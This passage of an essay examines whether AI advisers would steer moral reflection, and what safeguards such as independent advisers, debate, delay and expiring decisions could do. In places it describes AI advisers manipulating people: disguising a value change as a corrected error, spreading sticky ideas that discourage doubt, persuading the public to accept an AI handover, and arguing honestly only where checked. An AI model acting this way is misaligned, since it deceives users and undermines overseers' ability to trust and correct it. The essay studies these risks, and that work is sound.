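So far the worry has been that AI would lead reflection astray. It is a separate matter where reflection would go if nobody interfered. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, picture it as at least partly a random walk, in which many views start close together and wander. A small calculation shows what this implies. Suppose each person's view moves one unit left or right at random at every step. After *n* steps, the typical distance between two people who started together is

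√(2*n*)

which is about 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose that before each step, something also draws everyone a tenth of the way back towards a single point. The typical distance then levels off at about 3 units, however long they walk.

People's views might stay close together because good arguments gradually reveal moral truth, or because everybody uses the same AI adviser. The agreement alone wouldn't show which explanation was right, so we would also need to look at people who used different advisers. If they reached the same views too, the advisers' influence would be a less likely explanation, as long as the advisers didn't share a bias.

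Forethought doubts that moral truth would be enough to bring people to agreement. It accepts that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because reflection would then have something to converge on. But philosophers disagree about whether believing a moral claim automatically motivates a person to act on it. If it does, people may avoid arguments that would make them give up what they want, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the conclusion without changing what they do.

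Under moral anti-realism, people converge only if their different ways of reflecting happen to lead to the same values. One person may trust strong intuitions and another may prefer simple theories, and no moral fact independent of them settles who is right. Even two people who decide that only pleasure and suffering matter would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including experiences no human has had.

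This argument is stronger for some questions than for others. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, and small differences about how to use a galaxy could make the outcome much worse by each side's standards. But a vote on assisted dying offers only a few options, and people with quite different theories can choose the same one. Free reflection could therefore produce broad agreement on a law while people's deeper values continued to diverge.

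People may also not reflect very openly. Forethought points out that politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. An environmentalist or a religious believer could do the same with AI, accepting only reflection that holds certain beliefs fixed. If the two choose different advisers, they could each reflect for a lifetime without coming any closer to agreement.

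A few ideas might spread for reasons unrelated to their merits. The essay imagines some that are so catchy that people who consider them are likely to adopt them, and that also discourage second thoughts. An AI that searched millions of arguments for the ones that best hold people's attention might find such ideas much sooner than human culture would. Society would then converge on the ideas that are hardest to stop believing.

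### What near-unanimity would suggest

If people who reflect freely on values usually remain divided, near-unanimity after years of AI advice is a warning sign, though its strength depends on the question. To use invented figures, suppose an observer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that one source has steered the debate, and that steering leads to near-unanimity 80 per cent of the time.

| What the dispute is about | How often free reflection ends in near-unanimity | Chance of steering once near-unanimity appears |
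|---|---|---|
| Pure value | 5% | 80% |
| Mostly facts | 60% | 25% |

The calculation for the first row is (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.8. In the second row, the same near-unanimity raises her suspicion only from 20 to 25 per cent, because an honest adviser that corrected people's mistakes would often produce it too.

AI might produce agreement simply by removing errors, which is a serious objection to treating all agreement as suspect. An observer can check whether this happened. If AI advisers united a country by correcting factual mistakes, people should be able to name the belief that changed, and the evidence should convince experts who never used those advisers. An adviser might also claim to have corrected an error in reasoning when it has really replaced a value. For instance, it could tell a man that his objection to killing is only a bias. If he had really made an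 error in reasoning, he could recognise it by his own standards once someone pointed it out, though an adviser he has consulted for years may have influenced those standards too.

Someone who thinks moral truth exerts a strong pull should replace the 5 per cent in the first row with a much higher figure, and would then find unanimity less alarming. The inference therefore depends on how strong the case against convergence is. It is strongest when people quickly agree on a view that most of them had found strange. As Forethought notes, an argument that would move someone after a million years of thought won't necessarily move her this week, just as a visitor would have struggled to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. If an adviser does persuade her within a week, something other than the argument may be part of the reason.

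Agreement that has lasted for generations can have a doubtful origin too. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, and the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president reported a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The change may well have been for the better, but its persistence doesn't show that reflection produced it.

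### What the safeguards would need

If several developers supply advisers, no single company can set the moral starting point for everyone, but this helps only if the advisers make different mistakes. Suppose each of five advisers would endorse a certain kind of bad argument 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five endorse it about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). If similar training data has given them all a weakness for the same one in five of these arguments, all five endorse at least 20 per cent of them. The thinking-partner experiment suggests that such shared leanings are a real possibility.

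Developers could try to make their AIs differ on purpose. In a Forethought conversation about handing decisions to AI, Moorhouse and the blogger Matthew Adelstein discuss training AIs on different "epistemic constitutions", or principles of good reasoning, and seeing whether they converge. Agreement between such systems would be much better evidence than agreement between near-copies. But if every developer also trained its models not to give answers that people find weird, the systems might agree because of that shared training. The conversation also raises the concern that selecting against weird answers could lock in something mediocre. For the differences to help, people would also have to consult more than one adviser, and those who pick an adviser for its outlook may not want to.

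Hearing both sides protects listeners if good arguments have some advantage when the advocates are equally skilled. In the contest against expert humans, false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, which is discouraging. Researchers could test for this advantage in philosophy by planting a subtle fallacy in half of a set of moral arguments, having AI advocates attack and defend each one, and checking whether listeners become better at spotting the flawed ones. A good result would show that debate exposes bad logic, but not that it exposes false moral premises, because the researchers wouldn't know for certain which premises were false.

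Developers might also train a model to be less persuasive when it is wrong, by penalising it whenever it convinces someone of something provably false. The model could learn to argue well only for what is true in general, or it could learn to be careful only where someone can check. *Risks from AI persuasion* also suggests tools for listeners, such as software that rewrites a speech to keep its ideas and remove its charisma. This would help protect people from being swayed by a speaker's voice or looks, but not by a flawed argument that is still convincing in writing.

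Slow decisions give temporary persuasion time to wear off, as most of it did in the expert contest. A country that required two votes, held a year apart, would remove much of the effect of a single conversation. But the wait would do little to counter an adviser that people talked to every evening between the votes. Delay also requires rivals to wait, because a country or company that decides faster could gain an advantage and pressure everyone else to hurry.

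Being able to reverse a decision helps only if people can notice that something went wrong and still want to change it. Mele's brainwashed philosopher Beth could have had every right to return to her old values and never used it. Dai similarly says of his own proposal for AIs that could undo corrupted values that corruption from before the system was in place would probably remain. One remedy is to make major decisions expire unless people renew them, and to include some citizens who have not used the advisers in the renewal decision. Those citizens would need protection from both the persuaded majority and the AI.

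Reversibility also conflicts with binding oneself in advance as a protection. Moorhouse and Adelstein discuss whether people should be able to take control back from AI or should tie themselves to the mast, as Odysseus did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A society that expects strong persuasion later may want to bind itself now, but it would then be stuck with any mistakes it had already made. A long waiting period for changes seems better than either extreme, because it keeps people from acting on a sudden enthusiasm and still lets them correct old mistakes.

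Forethought expects more from compromise than from convergence. Compromise needs power to be spread widely enough that people with many different views have a say, and rules that stop a majority from banning what a minority values most. It works less well between people who care about the same thing in incompatible ways. For example, two groups that want the same temple for different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that cares only about forests.

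Persuasion could also make people easier to extort. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Dai observed in his exchange with Shah that people who are unsure what they value are easier targets for such threats, and Shah agreed. An AI working for Alice might convince Bob that one kind of suffering outweighs everything else, then threaten to cause it. Mediators like those that draft group statements could help people find fair terms, but they don't stop anyone from using persuasion this way before the talks begin.

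### What this means for waiting

One response is that people should settle important questions now, because if persuasion keeps getting stronger, their judgement may never again be as much their own. The opposing response, which MacAskill gives in the interview with Wiblin, is that locking in today's best guesses could permanently entrench mistakes that people can't yet see. On this view, the danger of persuasion is a reason to protect the conditions for reflection rather than abandon reflection.

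A simple model shows when each response is right. Suppose people have a 30 per cent chance of choosing well if they decide a contested question now, a 70 per cent chance after good reflection, and a 10 per cent chance after reflection that persuasive AI has spoiled. If *q* is the chance of spoiling, waiting is better when

0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q* > 0.3

which means when *q* is below two-thirds. Every ten-point reduction in *q* also adds six points to the chance of choosing well, so protecting reflection is valuable even when waiting is already the better choice.

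The result changes for questions on which people already have good reason to be confident. If the chance of being right about whether slavery is wrong is 95 per cent now, 99 per cent after good reflection and still 10 per cent after spoiled reflection, waiting is better only if the chance of spoiling is below about 4.5 per cent. All these figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Persuasive AI is a good reason to entrench a few well-tested commitments soon, but a much weaker reason to rush decisions about population ethics or the use of distant galaxies, where present opinion is little better than a guess.

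Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. They might well reason better than the politicians who would otherwise decide. But someone has to test them first, and Forethought's conversation raises the problem of whether people could recognise an AI that was better than humans at philosophy. The testers would be judging arguments beyond their own ability, which is where Dai thinks they are easiest to mislead. An AI that changes its values in response to argument could also be persuaded by a bad one. And if the AIs persuaded the public to agree to the handover, that consent would be open to the same doubts as any other agreement the AIs had produced.

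Dai would pause AI development first, and argues that if this pause lasted until AI was competent at philosophy and long-range strategy, later pauses would be easier to arrange. A pause would protect reflection most directly, but governments would have to enforce it, perhaps for decades, and critics doubt that a philosophical problem that is unsolved and may be unsolvable can justify such a long pause. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a conversation between Dai and Moorhouse, considers whether a good future needs philosophical convergence at all or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If they are, people could begin much sooner, with expiry dates on major decisions, advisers that are independent of one another, and groups of citizens who reflect without AI.
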